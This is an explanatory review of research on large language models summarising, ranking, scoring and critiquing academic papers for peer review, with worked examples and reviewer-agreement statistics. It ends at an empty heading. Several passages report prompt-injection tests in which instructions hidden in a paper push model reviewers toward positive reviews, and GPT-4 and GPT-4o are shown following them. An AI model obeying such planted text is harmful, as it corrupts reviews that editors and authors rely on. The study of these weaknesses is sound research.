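# How well large language models summarise, score and critique academic papers, and why the results differ by task

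## What models are asked to do with academic papers

Large language models are trained on large amounts of text and answer written requests in text. Researchers, conferences and publishers use them on academic papers, especially in peer review, where other researchers read a paper and advise an editor whether to publish it. Most of this work consists of four tasks. Summarising is restating a paper in shorter form, pairwise comparison is choosing the better of two papers, scoring is giving a paper a number for its quality, and critique is writing separate criticisms that a reader can check one by one. A model can do one of these tasks well and another badly, but it can also seem better at one only because that task is easier to test, and telling the two cases apart takes some care.

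### One paper, four answers

Take an invented paper. Forty students learn 60 Swahili words after lunch. Twenty of them volunteer for a 20-minute nap, and the other 20 stay awake and read magazines. The next day the nappers remember 34 words on average and the readers 29. The authors conclude that napping helps people learn vocabulary. A model might give these answers:

- Summary: "Forty students learned 60 Swahili words. The 20 who then napped remembered 34 the next day, against 29 for the 20 who stayed awake. The authors conclude that napping helps people learn vocabulary."
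- Pairwise comparison, with a second invented paper whose authors drew lots to decide who would nap: "The second paper is better."
- Score: "3 out of 6."
- Critique: "The students chose for themselves whether to nap. The nappers may have been keener or better at languages to begin with, and without a test before the nap the authors cannot rule this out."

The summary repeats a conclusion that the critique rejects, but both are good answers, because a summary has to report the paper's claims, including any that do not follow. The critique requires knowledge from outside the paper, in this case that people who volunteer for something often differ from people who don't. The score is the shortest answer and the hardest to interpret, since a 3 might reflect the problem with the volunteers, the small sample or a low opinion of nap research.

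### Where each task occurs in peer review

An editor who receives the nap paper first decides whether to send it to reviewers, and a summary helps with that decision. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (Li, Qin and Liu Sheng, 2025), which tested one model on all four tasks, also assigns pairwise comparison to the editor, because someone with few reviewers and few free slots has to choose among many manuscripts. Reviewers provide the scores, which the editor uses in making a decision, and the critique, which the authors use to revise.

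NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, collects three of the four on a single form. Reviewers first write a summary, which should not criticise the paper and which its authors "should generally agree" with. They then describe the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Finally, they give marks from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), on which the nap paper's 3 means "borderline reject". An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, makes the decision. NeurIPS tells area chairs not to focus too much on the scores and to look carefully at the comments, so even human reviewers' scores do not determine the decision on their own.

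Conferences have begun to regulate the use of models task by task. ICML, another large machine learning conference, has two policies for 2026. The stricter one bans models from reviewing altogether. The more permissive one lets a reviewer ask a model to explain a concept, find related work or polish a finished review, but not to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or judge its quality. ICML wants to keep human assessment at the centre, which is probably why it rules out even summaries. The *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* at ICLR, a third such conference, lets reviewers use a model if they disclose it and also submit an assessment they wrote themselves.

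Critique is the task that has moved furthest into everyday use. The organisers of AAAI-26, a general conference on artificial intelligence, ran an AI reviewer on all 22,977 main-track submissions (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 2026). Participants broadly found the reviews useful, though the system misread some equations and tables and had trouble separating major problems from minor ones (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). In October 2026, after pilots on more than 15,000 manuscripts, Google released Deep Review, a tool that flags mathematical errors, logical gaps and unsupported claims (Buntz, *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors*, 2026). Later that month, Times Higher Education reported that the publisher Springer Nature and Google DeepMind were working on an assistant for peer reviewers (*Google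 DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool*, 2026).

### What counts as a good answer

A reader can check each sentence of the summary against the nap paper. If the model had written that the researchers assigned students to nap, the paper would show that was false. Omissions are harder to judge. Every sentence of the sample summary is accurate, but it leaves out that the nappers volunteered, arguably the most important fact about the study. Whether that makes it a bad summary depends on what the reader wanted it for.

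Readers can check in the paper whether the students really volunteered, but judging whether that matters takes knowledge of the field. In a study by Kim and colleagues, experts first decided whether a criticism was correct, meaning that the problem exists in the paper. If it was, they rated its significance on three levels, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. In one well-supported example from their paper, an AI model objected that the central calculation of a chemistry method could break down numerically, and cited a sentence from the manuscript, lines from the authors' code and a warning in the software's documentation.

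The nap paper's text doesn't settle whether its score should be 3 or 4, so a tester has to check the model's output against a reference judgement, which is a human score, decision or text. For scores, this means what other people thought of the paper or what happened to it later, such as how often other researchers cited it. Pairwise comparison also needs a reference judgement, unless the tester builds the pair so that one paper is better by design, as in the version of the nap study with drawn lots. Real papers are hard to rank even for the people who wrote them. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey in which co-authors ranked their joint papers and disagreed with each other about a third of the time.

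A score that matches a human reviewer's is also weak evidence about the quality of a critique. Two reviewers could both give the nap paper a 3, one because of the volunteers and the other because of a misread table. Kim and colleagues raise this problem with the many studies that judge AI reviewers by whether their scores or verdicts match human ones.

### How often human reviewers agree

The best evidence on human disagreement comes from two experiments at NeurIPS. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

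| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%, but most of their agreement was on papers that both rejected. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, and Committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted. Beygelzimer and colleagues put the share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected at 49.5% for 2014. When they repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the share was 50.6%, and the committees disagreed on 23.0% of all papers.

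These committees were still much more consistent than random selection would have been. Had both accepted papers at random at the 2021 rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers rather than 23.0%, and each would have rejected about 77% of the other's choices. Some of the disagreements were over papers that an area chair had marked as able to go either way, and counting those as agreements lowers the 2021 disagreement rate to 16.0%. The committees hardly agreed on the top papers. They picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or special mention, and only three papers were on both lists.

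Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the scores. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as

score = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

where *f*ᵢ is the quality on which all reviewers of the paper agree, *b*ⱼ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and *e*ᵢⱼ is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. Fitted to around 6,000 scores, the model gave variances of 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for generosity and 1.27 for particular opinion. With generosity removed, then, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that the other reviewers did not share.

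Even if the committees had agreed, they could still have been wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that agree perfectly but uselessly because both pick papers by the number of references. Seven years later, they compared the 2014 scores with citations and found a correlation of 0.051 among 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. The reviewers seem to have been reasonably good at recognising weak papers but poor at predicting which good ones would be influential, at least as far as citations measure influence.

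Conferences have shown little sign of becoming more consistent since then. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public scores to estimate that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers at ICLR between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. This estimate comes from a simulation and is probably too low, because the simulation gave 21.9% with four reviewers per paper, whereas the 2021 experiment found 26.6% when withdrawn papers were excluded. Any test that compares a model's scores with human scores is affected by this noise.

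### Two ways to measure agreement

Suppose that human reviewers and a model both score five papers, each on its own ten-point scale.

| Paper | Human score | Human rank | Model score | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 8.3 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 8.4 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 8.2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8.0 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 5 | 8.1 | 4 |

Rank correlation measures how far two sets of scores put papers in the same order, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to -1 (the reverse order). The most common form, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a paper's two ranks and *n* is the number of papers. Here four papers are each one place off, so the squares add up to 4 and the result is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. This is high even though the model gave every paper nearly the same mark and scored E much too high, because rank correlation depends only on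 the order. For comparison, the average scores of the two NeurIPS committees had a correlation of 0.55 in 2014 and 0.586 in 2021. Those are Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves instead of the ranks but have the same range.

AUC (area under the curve) applies when the reference judgement is a yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. If the conference accepted A and B and rejected the rest, there are six pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper. The model scores the accepted paper higher in all six, so its AUC is 1.0, even though it ranks A and B in the wrong order. If it had given C 8.35, C would have ranked above A, and the AUC would be five sixths, or 0.83.

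Counting how often the model's verdict matches the conference's, instead of using AUC, can be badly misleading. A model that rejected every paper would have agreed with a 2021 NeurIPS committee about 77% of the time, as often as a second committee reviewing the same papers did. Its AUC would still be 0.5, which is no better than chance.

An AUC also depends on what information the judge is given. Huang predicted ICLR decisions from the reviewers' own scores with an AUC of 0.933. The area chairs had those scores when they decided, so the task is much harder for a model given only the paper, and 0.933 would be an unfair target for it.

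### The first split results

The idea that models are good at some of these tasks and bad at others goes back to 2023. In *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on three tasks. For one, they wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with a deliberate error, and GPT-4 found the error in seven. They counted a success if any of nine attempts caught it, and the model sometimes reported errors that were not there. The six papers where it failed all lacked a complete proof, so GPT-4 would have needed outside knowledge to see the error. For another task, GPT-4 checked authors' answers to a conference checklist, on matters such as whether a paper gives enough detail, and was right on 86.6% of 119 items.

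Liu and Shah wrote ten pairs of abstracts in which one was clearly better, and GPT-4 chose wrongly in six. It favoured pompous language and positive results, and in one case followed an instruction hidden in the text. With only ten pairs, six errors could easily come from random guessing. Several pairs were also designed to mislead the model, so the result is better evidence of how easily GPT-4 could be fooled than of how it would have ranked ordinary papers.

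Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, studied critique on a much larger scale, comparing GPT-4's comments with human reviews of 3,096 papers in Nature journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions. For the Nature papers, 30.85% of GPT-4's points matched those of a given human reviewer, about the same as the 28.58% overlap between two humans. When the researchers swapped GPT-4's comments between papers, the overlap fell to 0.43%, which shows that the comments were not generic. Of 308 researchers who received feedback on their own work, 57.4% found it helpful or very helpful, although they had signed up for it.

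However, GPT-4 and human reviewers emphasised different things. On the ICLR papers, GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research 7.27 times as often as humans did, and was 10.69 times less likely to comment on novelty. Human reviewers were also far more likely to ask for ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters. Overlap measures only whether a human raised the same point, so the model scores higher for sharing a reviewer's mistake and lower for making a correct point that every reviewer missed.

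Both studies describe a model that is now more than three years old. In October 2026, King and Worthington reported in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that another model and former journal editors, judging blind, preferred reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 to those by well-paid human experts.

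## A worked example with one model and four tasks

Li and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Pro all four tasks on the same set of articles. They concluded that it summarised acceptably but did worse on tasks that required more scientific understanding, and worst on critique. Their August 2025 paper gives its prompts and formulas in full, so readers can check that conclusion against the numbers, several of which don't support it.

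### The design of the study

The 246 articles appeared between 2022 and 2024 in three leading journals of information systems, the study of how people and organisations use information technology. The articles average about 11,800 words, but Li and colleagues gave the model only the introduction and conclusion of each. They attribute this to the model's input limit of 30,720 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Their paper equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 words, so an average article takes 15,000 to 20,000 tokens and would have fitted. Two articles together would often exceed the limit, so it explains the choice for pairwise comparison but not for the other tasks.

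| Task | Request to the model | Role | Quality tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Write keywords, and an abstract of up to 300 words | Oracle | Reliability |
| Pairwise comparison | Say which of two articles is better | Judgmental arbiter | Scalability |
| Scoring | Rate the article's quality from 1 to 10 | Knowledgeable arbiter | Discrimination |
| Critique | List up to three criticisms | Collaborator | Insightfulness |

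The researchers ran each prompt five times because the model's answers vary from one run to the next. They also paid 87 people to rate the abstracts and critiques. Nearly all were PhD students at business and engineering schools, and 41 were in their first year.

The roles are adapted from *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024), which describes four visions that scientists have of AI. An Oracle digests the literature, a Surrogate supplies data (for example by standing in for human participants), a Quant analyses large datasets, and an Arbiter evaluates papers. Li and colleagues dropped two of these, split the Arbiter in two and added the collaborator. Messeri and Crockett mention collaborators only to warn that scientists who treat AI tools as partners may come to believe they understand more than they do. They also include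 writing reviews in the Arbiter's role, which would put critique alongside scoring in difficulty instead of above it. Li and colleagues therefore assumed the order of difficulty when they designed the study.

### Summaries and word overlap

Li and colleagues tested the abstracts by comparing them with the published ones, using four measures of overlap that each run from 0 to 1.

- The Jaccard index is the number of different words that both texts contain, divided by the number of different words that appear in either.
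- Cosine similarity treats each text as a list of word counts, gives more weight to unusual words, and measures the angle between the two lists.
- BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference text, with a penalty if the model's text is shorter. Standard versions also count runs of several words.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that series by the length of each text and combines the two results into a kind of average.

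None of these metrics measures meaning. Suppose a sentence in the nap paper was "Napping helps people learn vocabulary", and a model wrote one of two versions of it. For simplicity, the cosine similarities in the table weight all words equally, and the BLEU scores count only single words.

| Model's sentence | Jaccard | Cosine | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who nap remember more words | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
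| Napping never helps people learn vocabulary | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The fair paraphrase scores badly, while the false sentence scores very well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that two valid texts may have no words in common, which is part of the problem.

Gemini's abstracts averaged 0.21 on Jaccard, 0.60 on cosine similarity, 0.05 on BLEU and 0.31 on ROUGE-L. It's hard to say whether these scores are good, because two researchers writing abstracts for the same article would also use different words, and the study has no such pair for comparison. It also has no shuffled baseline like the one Liang and colleagues used for critiques. For the keywords, the measures give conflicting results. By Jaccard, Gemini did far better on regular articles in *Information Systems Research* than on those in the *Journal of Management Information Systems* (0.089 against 0.019), but by cosine similarity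 it did slightly worse (0.357 against 0.381).

The human ratings are more informative. Raters had up to three minutes to compare Gemini's abstract with the published one and rate its reliability from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.34. They didn't see the article in this task, so they could mistake a correct detail missing from the published abstract for an invention, or overlook an error about something the published abstract didn't mention. The ratings also seem to cover only part of the sample. The 87 raters marked 12 abstracts each, with six ratings per abstract, which makes 174 articles instead of 246, and only two of the three journals appear in the raters' instructions.

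### An error rate without an answer key

For pairwise comparison, Li and colleagues compared articles only within groups, such as the regular articles from one journal. They asked about every pair twice, with each article first in turn, because Gemini's answer often changed with the order. Their analysis assumes that one article in each pair really is better, and that every answer is wrong with the same probability ε, independently of the others. Two answers about a pair can then turn out in three ways:

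- Both are right, with probability (1 − ε)².
- Both are wrong, with probability ε².
- They conflict, with probability 2ε(1 − ε), and the pair counts as a tie.

If ε is 0.40, both answers are right for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and wrong for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, which leaves 48% tied.

The next step turns the pairs into a ranking by Copeland counting. An article gets 1 point for each article it beats, −1 for each that beats it and 0 for a tie, and the totals give the order. With five articles and no errors, the totals are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. If the judge's only error is to tie the top two, the totals become 3, 3, 0, −2 and −4. The two sequences differ by 1 in first place and by 1 in second, so the distance between them is 2.

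Li and colleagues used this distance to estimate ε. They calculated how far the totals would stray from the perfect sequence at different values of ε, then picked the value that best matched Gemini's totals. It was 0.22 for articles from *Management Science* and between 0.35 and 0.41 for the other four groups. These values are the paper's "error rate" of 22% to 41%.

This estimated error rate measures only how consistent Gemini's answers are with each other, because nobody had established which articles were better. A model that always preferred the article whose title came first in the alphabet would produce the perfect sequence and have an estimated error rate of zero. Li and colleagues point out that their figure is lower than the 60% that Liu and Shah reported for GPT-4, but that 60% measures something different, the share of wrong choices in pairs where one abstract was known to be better.

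### Steady preferences counted as random mistakes

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, because many model judges consistently favour the text in one position. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which Li and colleagues cite, found that most of the judges it covered favoured the first answer. *BayesJudge* (2026), which studied judges comparing summaries, found a preference for the second. When order affected the verdict, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever text came second both times in 83% of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 87%.

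A steady lean can produce the same estimate as random mistakes while meaning something quite different. Compare a judge that errs at random 40% of the time with one that recognises the better article in a fifth of pairs and picks whichever comes second in the rest:

| Judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, ε = 0.40 | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| Steady lean to second place | 20% | 0% | 80% |

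In both rows, the percentage of right verdicts minus the percentage of wrong ones is 20%. Both judges' Copeland totals would therefore average a fifth of their perfect values, and the method would give nearly the same error rate for both. But the second judge never places a worse article above a better one in any pair. All its failures are ties, which an editor can see and pass to a human. The share of ties would help distinguish the judges, but Li and colleagues plot the ties for one group of articles without counting them.

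The inconsistency is real, whatever its cause, and it persists in newer models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25.3% of pairs of general answers when the order changed. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports rates from 24% to 53% for four more recent judges that had to choose one of two summaries. The estimates for Gemini Pro imply 34% to 48%, which is within that range, although neither of the later studies used academic papers.

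### Whether rankings get worse with more papers

Li and colleagues call Gemini's comparisons "faintly scalable", meaning that they work less well the more articles there are to rank. They argue that with more articles, each one is less likely to get exactly the right Copeland total. The best of *N* articles, for example, has to win all its comparisons in both orders, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^(2(*N* − 1)). At ε = 0.40, that is 1.7% with five articles and 0.01% with ten.

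The proof contains a slip for lower-ranked articles. It counts the cases where an undeserved loss cancels an undeserved win and leaves the total correct, but it omits those where ties cancel, such as when the second-best article ties with both the best and a weaker one. For the second-best of five articles, the published formula gives 2.7%, and including ties raises this to 15.6%.

The larger problem is that hardly anyone needs exact totals. An editor with 84 manuscripts wants the good ones near the top. If errors really were independent, as assumed, a longer list would make the overall ranking more accurate, not less. As the number of articles grows, the expected gap between the best and the average article grows in proportion, but the random noise in each total grows only with the square root of that number. At ε = 0.40, the totals would have a correlation of roughly 0.5 with the correct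 ones for ten articles and about 0.84 for 84.

Shah and Wainwright (2015) make the same distinction in ranking theory. In *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, they treat recovering the exact order and recovering an approximate set of top items as separate problems. They show that when every answer is right with probability ½ + γ, Copeland counting can recover the exact order from on the order of *n*³ log *n* / γ² comparisons. Asking about every pair twice gives only about *n*² answers, so Li and colleagues are right that an exact order is usually out of reach without many repeats.

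Shah and Wainwright also point out that, under a constant error rate, the best item is as likely to beat the second-best as to beat the worst. That can't be true of real papers, where close calls are harder, so the 0.84 follows from the assumptions and is not an estimate of how well Gemini ranked anything. But the number of comparisons does grow quickly. Ten articles make 45 pairs, and the 84 regular articles from *Information Systems Research* make 3,486, or 6,972 questions if each pair is presented in both orders.

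### Scores between 6.0 and 9.6

Gemini gave the articles an average score of 8.3 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.50 and a range of 6.0 to 9.6. Li and colleagues conclude that its scoring is "prone to poor discrimination", because scores clustered this closely may not show small differences in quality.

They derive a formula for how small a difference it can show. Suppose that the model's scores rise in a straight line with true quality, and that its smallest step is 0.1. If the average article is truly *a* points better than the worst one, and the model's scores put them *b* points apart, then each point on the model's scale stands for *a*/*b* points of true quality. The smallest true difference that shows up in the scores is therefore

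0.1 × *a* / *b*

Gemini's scores give *b* = 8.3 − 6.0 = 2.3. True quality is unknown, so Li and colleagues assume that its average is between 8 and 9 and its minimum between 5 and 7. The least favourable combination is an average of 9 and a minimum of 5, which makes *a* equal to 4 and the result 0.1 × 4 / 2.3 = 0.17. Even then, the formula hardly shows poor discrimination, because Gemini's scores could separate articles that differ by about a sixth of a point on a ten-point scale. A human reviewer who has to choose a whole number from 1 to 6 can't make distinctions nearly that fine.

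It doesn't show good discrimination either, because it doesn't account for noise. A step of 0.1 means little if the same article gets 8.2 on one run and 8.6 on the next. Li and colleagues ran each prompt five times but don't report how much a single article's scores varied between runs.

The bunching is hard to interpret because all 246 articles had already passed peer review at top journals. A careful human might also have scored most of them around 8. This problem, called range restriction, can make any judge look unable to tell papers apart. The articles also had no quality labels, so there was no way to check whether those scored 9 were better than those scored 7.

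The study compares the scores with each article's downloads, views, citations and time to acceptance. The scores had a weak but statistically significant correlation with downloads (0.24) and no significant correlation with the other three. The Copeland totals did not correlate significantly with any of the four. All four are imperfect measures of quality; downloads, for example, also depend on how fashionable the topic is. Even a good judge's scores might correlate weakly with them when the articles are this similar.

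To see whether the results depended on wording, Li and colleagues replaced "quality" in the scoring and comparison prompts with "information density", "scientific value" or "comprehension difficulty". They count small changes in the results as evidence of robustness, and across all their prompt variations 39 of 58 measurements changed by less than 5%. That interpretation is open to some doubt, because difficulty and quality are different things. If a model gives articles the same average score when asked about either one, it may not be responding to the question.

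### Critiques of articles the model had not seen in full

Gemini made three criticisms of each of the 246 articles in each of five runs, 3,690 in total. It gave most of them a short heading, and Li and colleagues grouped headings with similar wording. The most common was "lack of empirical evidence" (181 occurrences), followed by limited generalisability (99) and narrow scope (78).

The top complaint looks odd for journals that publish a lot of empirical work. The most likely explanation is that Gemini was not given the methods or results sections, where most of the evidence would be. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues did not repeat the task with full articles. The same explanation fits other categories of complaint. Gemini produced 62 criticisms of thin coverage of earlier research and 61 of weak theoretical foundations, and articles often deal with both in sections of their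 own. The paper quotes one criticism that the introduction mentioned a particular theory but did not set it out in detail. A reviewer with the whole article could have checked whether a later section did.

It is also not entirely clear how repetitive the critiques were. The 25 most common groups of headings account for about a quarter of all the criticisms, and many of them would suit almost any article. But 2,089 headings occur only once, although some of those must be rewordings of others. The counts combine five runs on each article, so a valid point made in every run is counted five times, even though such consistency is normally desirable.

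Li and colleagues also used the overlap measures to compare the critiques with the text that Gemini had read. The 15 criticisms of an article, taken together, had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with that text, which the authors interpret as a sign that critique was "approaching content reproduction". But a criticism has to use an article's terms to be about it. A specific objection to the nap study would mention naps, volunteers and Swahili words, and would score higher than a vague one.

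### Why the four results do not form a ladder

The human ratings are the clearest evidence that critique was the weaker task. Raters gave the critiques an average of 3.08 out of 5 and the abstracts 3.34, a statistically significant difference. The medians are closer, at 3.25 for critiques and 3.33 for abstracts, and the most common average rating for an article was higher for critiques (3.50) than for abstracts (3.33).

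The two ratings measure different things, however. For abstracts, raters judged reliability with the authors' own version beside them. For critiques, they read the introduction, the conclusion and Gemini's criticisms, with up to eight minutes for each article. The paper presents the result as a rating of insightfulness, but under the instructions in its appendix, raters were to judge "logicalness". A criticism can be logical without being insightful. For example, "the findings may not apply in other countries" follows from almost any study done in one country. So it's unclear what the critique score of 3.08 measures, and there's no basis for treating the 0.26 gap as the difference between Gemini's ability to summarise and its ability to criticise.

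The study also did not have the same students rate critiques by human reviewers. The case against Gemini would be much stronger if those critiques had received 4.5 than if they had received 3.1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their raters were less established than ordinary reviewers.

Comparison and scoring are even harder to place, because they share no scale with the other tasks. An estimated error rate of 40% cannot be ranked against a rating of 3.08 or a standard deviation of 0.50. The claim that performance fell from task to task depends on the order that Li and colleagues assumed at the start and on a separate judgement of each result.

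Three narrower findings still hold: Gemini Pro often reversed its preference when the articles swapped places, its scores clustered around 8.3, and it gave stock criticisms when it had only the introduction and conclusion. These findings are enough to support Li and colleagues' advice not to use models unchecked in peer review. They say they were not trying to keep up with the latest model and offer the study mainly as a workflow for others to apply. Others would have to apply it to a different model, because Google Cloud's *Model versions* page lists Gemini 1.0 Pro as retired in April 2025, four months before the paper's date, and the two releases of Gemini 1.5 Pro as retired that May and September.

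## Other tests that give the same model several tasks

Li, Qin and Liu Sheng tested only Gemini Pro, so their uneven results could be peculiar to that model or to their methods. Several other teams have since given models more than one task on the same papers. In most of these tests, models match human reviewers less closely in their criticisms than in their summaries, and they make broad judgements better than fine ones. But how a team measures performance often affects the size of these gaps, and sometimes which model scores higher.

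### Thirteen tasks on 240 papers

The broadest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models. Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *MMReview*, took 240 papers from 17 fields, 109 of them accepted and 131 rejected, and gave 21 models 13 tasks, mostly with the papers' human reviews as the reference judgement. Five tasks follow the steps of writing a review, four ask for an overall score or decision, one asks which of two papers is better, and three try to mislead the model. These are the results for three of the stronger models when they received only text:

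| Task | Measure | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Similarity to human text | 3.88 | 3.91 | 3.80 |
| Strengths | Similarity to human text | 3.84 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Weaknesses | Similarity to human text | 3.05 | 2.87 | 2.61 |
| Soundness, 1–4 | Average error | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Presentation, 1–4 | Average error | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Overall score from human reviews, 1–10 | Average error | 1.17 | 1.65 | 1.24 |
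| Overall score from the paper, 1–10 | Average error | 2.02 | 3.70 | 4.60 |
| The same, step by step | Average error | 2.01 | 3.65 | 4.28 |
| Accept or reject from human reviews | Correct | 84.6% | 80.3% | 74.1% |
| Better of two papers | Correct | 72.9% | 63.5% | 70.8% |
| Judging invented strengths | Average error | 2.98 | 3.92 | 3.73 |
| Judging invented weaknesses | Average error | 2.34 | 1.45 | 1.37 |
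| Ignoring a hidden instruction | Average change in score | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

A model judge gave the similarity ratings in the first three rows, and all 21 models were rated lower for weaknesses than for summaries. Ratings for strengths were about as high as those for summaries, so the models seem to have trouble with criticism and not with evaluation in general. The results differ on a second measure, BARTScore, which uses another language model to estimate how probable one text is given the other. Scores closer to zero are better. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −3.02 for summaries, −3.58 for strengths and −3.84 for weaknesses. Weaknesses still come last, but strengths are much closer to weaknesses than to summaries.

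Neither measure has a human baseline. Two people who summarise the same paper have to describe the same study, but they may well object to different things in it. Some of the gap between summaries and weaknesses could therefore come from disagreement among the human reviewers.

The results for soundness and presentation come from only 32 papers each. Gao and colleagues were surprised that smaller models did better than larger ones. However, six of the smaller models had exactly the same average errors, 0.47 for soundness and 0.44 for presentation. The most likely explanation is that each gave every paper the same mark. That produces a low error when most human marks are close together, but it doesn't show any ability to tell sound papers from unsound ones.

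Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall scores were off by 4.60 points on average, while scoring every paper 5.5 could never be off by more than 4.5. Yet the model chose the better of two papers almost as often as Claude Sonnet 4 did (68 times out of 96, against 70). This is possible because scores that are all far too high can still be in the right order. The pairwise results are also questionable. The highest, 74.0%, belongs to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one of the smallest models, which scored only 57.3% when it also received the figures and tables.

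For two of the misleading tasks, Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o reverse human comments, so that "the paper is clearly written" became "the paper is unclear", and asked models whether the reversed comments applied. The five largest models had an average error of 3.36 on invented strengths and 1.41 on invented weaknesses, which suggests that they accepted false praise more readily than false criticism. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such tests, points out that assessing a ready-made criticism is different from looking for errors unaided. In the third task, the paper contained a hidden instruction to write a positive review. This instruction raised GPT-4o's score for 36% of papers and Claude Sonnet 4's for 12%, though Claude lowered its score for another 26%.

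### Praise and criticism in the same review

*Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared the parts of a single review with each other. The team collected 6,495 human reviews of 1,683 ICLR and NeurIPS papers, keeping only papers whose reviewers largely agreed, and sorted the papers into good, borderline and weak. Five models then wrote full reviews of the same papers.

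The researchers measured content with a knowledge graph, a network of the technical terms in a text. Software picks out entities, such as methods, tasks, datasets and metrics, and links them with relations such as "used for" or "compare". In "the authors compare their parser with BERT on one dataset", the parser, BERT and the dataset would be three entities, and the comparison would link two of them. A review section with more entities mentions more technical content. These are the average numbers of entities for ICLR 2025:

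| Section and reviewer | Good papers | Borderline papers | Weak papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths, human | 6.04 | 4.46 | 3.47 |
| Strengths, GPT-4o | 6.99 | 7.29 | 7.28 |
| Weaknesses, human | 9.12 | 11.20 | 13.68 |
| Weaknesses, GPT-4o | 3.70 | 3.87 | 3.91 |

On good papers, GPT-4o named 15.74% more entities than humans in the strengths and 59.42% fewer in the weaknesses. On weak papers, where criticism matters more, it named 71.45% fewer in the weaknesses. The other models showed a similar overall pattern, though some occasionally named more entities than humans did.

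Counting entities doesn't measure whether a criticism is correct or important. The most serious objection to the nap study is that the students chose for themselves whether to nap, and stating it takes hardly any technical terms. A review that instead suggested testing caffeine, exercise and meditation, and measuring reaction time, would contain more entities but miss the main flaw. Longer texts also tend to contain more entities, so GPT-4o may have named fewer partly because it wrote less.

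Human reviewers named 50% more entities in the weaknesses they listed for weak papers than in those they listed for good ones, while GPT-4o named only 5.7% more. Length can't so easily explain GPT-4o's small increase, because a reviewer with a terse style could still write more about a bad paper than a good one. The small increase is better evidence of a problem than the 59.42% figure because it compares GPT-4o with itself.

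Li, Xiao and colleagues also checked whether the entities mentioned in each review appeared in the paper under review. In one set of reviews, GPT-4o's summaries had 24 outside entities for every 100 from the paper, compared with 41 in human summaries. In the weaknesses, GPT-4o had 98 and humans had 69. GPT-4o therefore stuck closely to the paper when summarising it but brought in a lot from elsewhere when criticising it. The count doesn't distinguish relevant knowledge from stock objections.

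Newer models still emphasise different things from human reviewers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 with reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, grouping the weaknesses they raised into 14 themes. Missing comparisons with existing methods came up more often in the models' reviews, and computing costs more often in the human reviews. These differences don't show whose criticisms were better.

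### Judging a paper or judging its reviews

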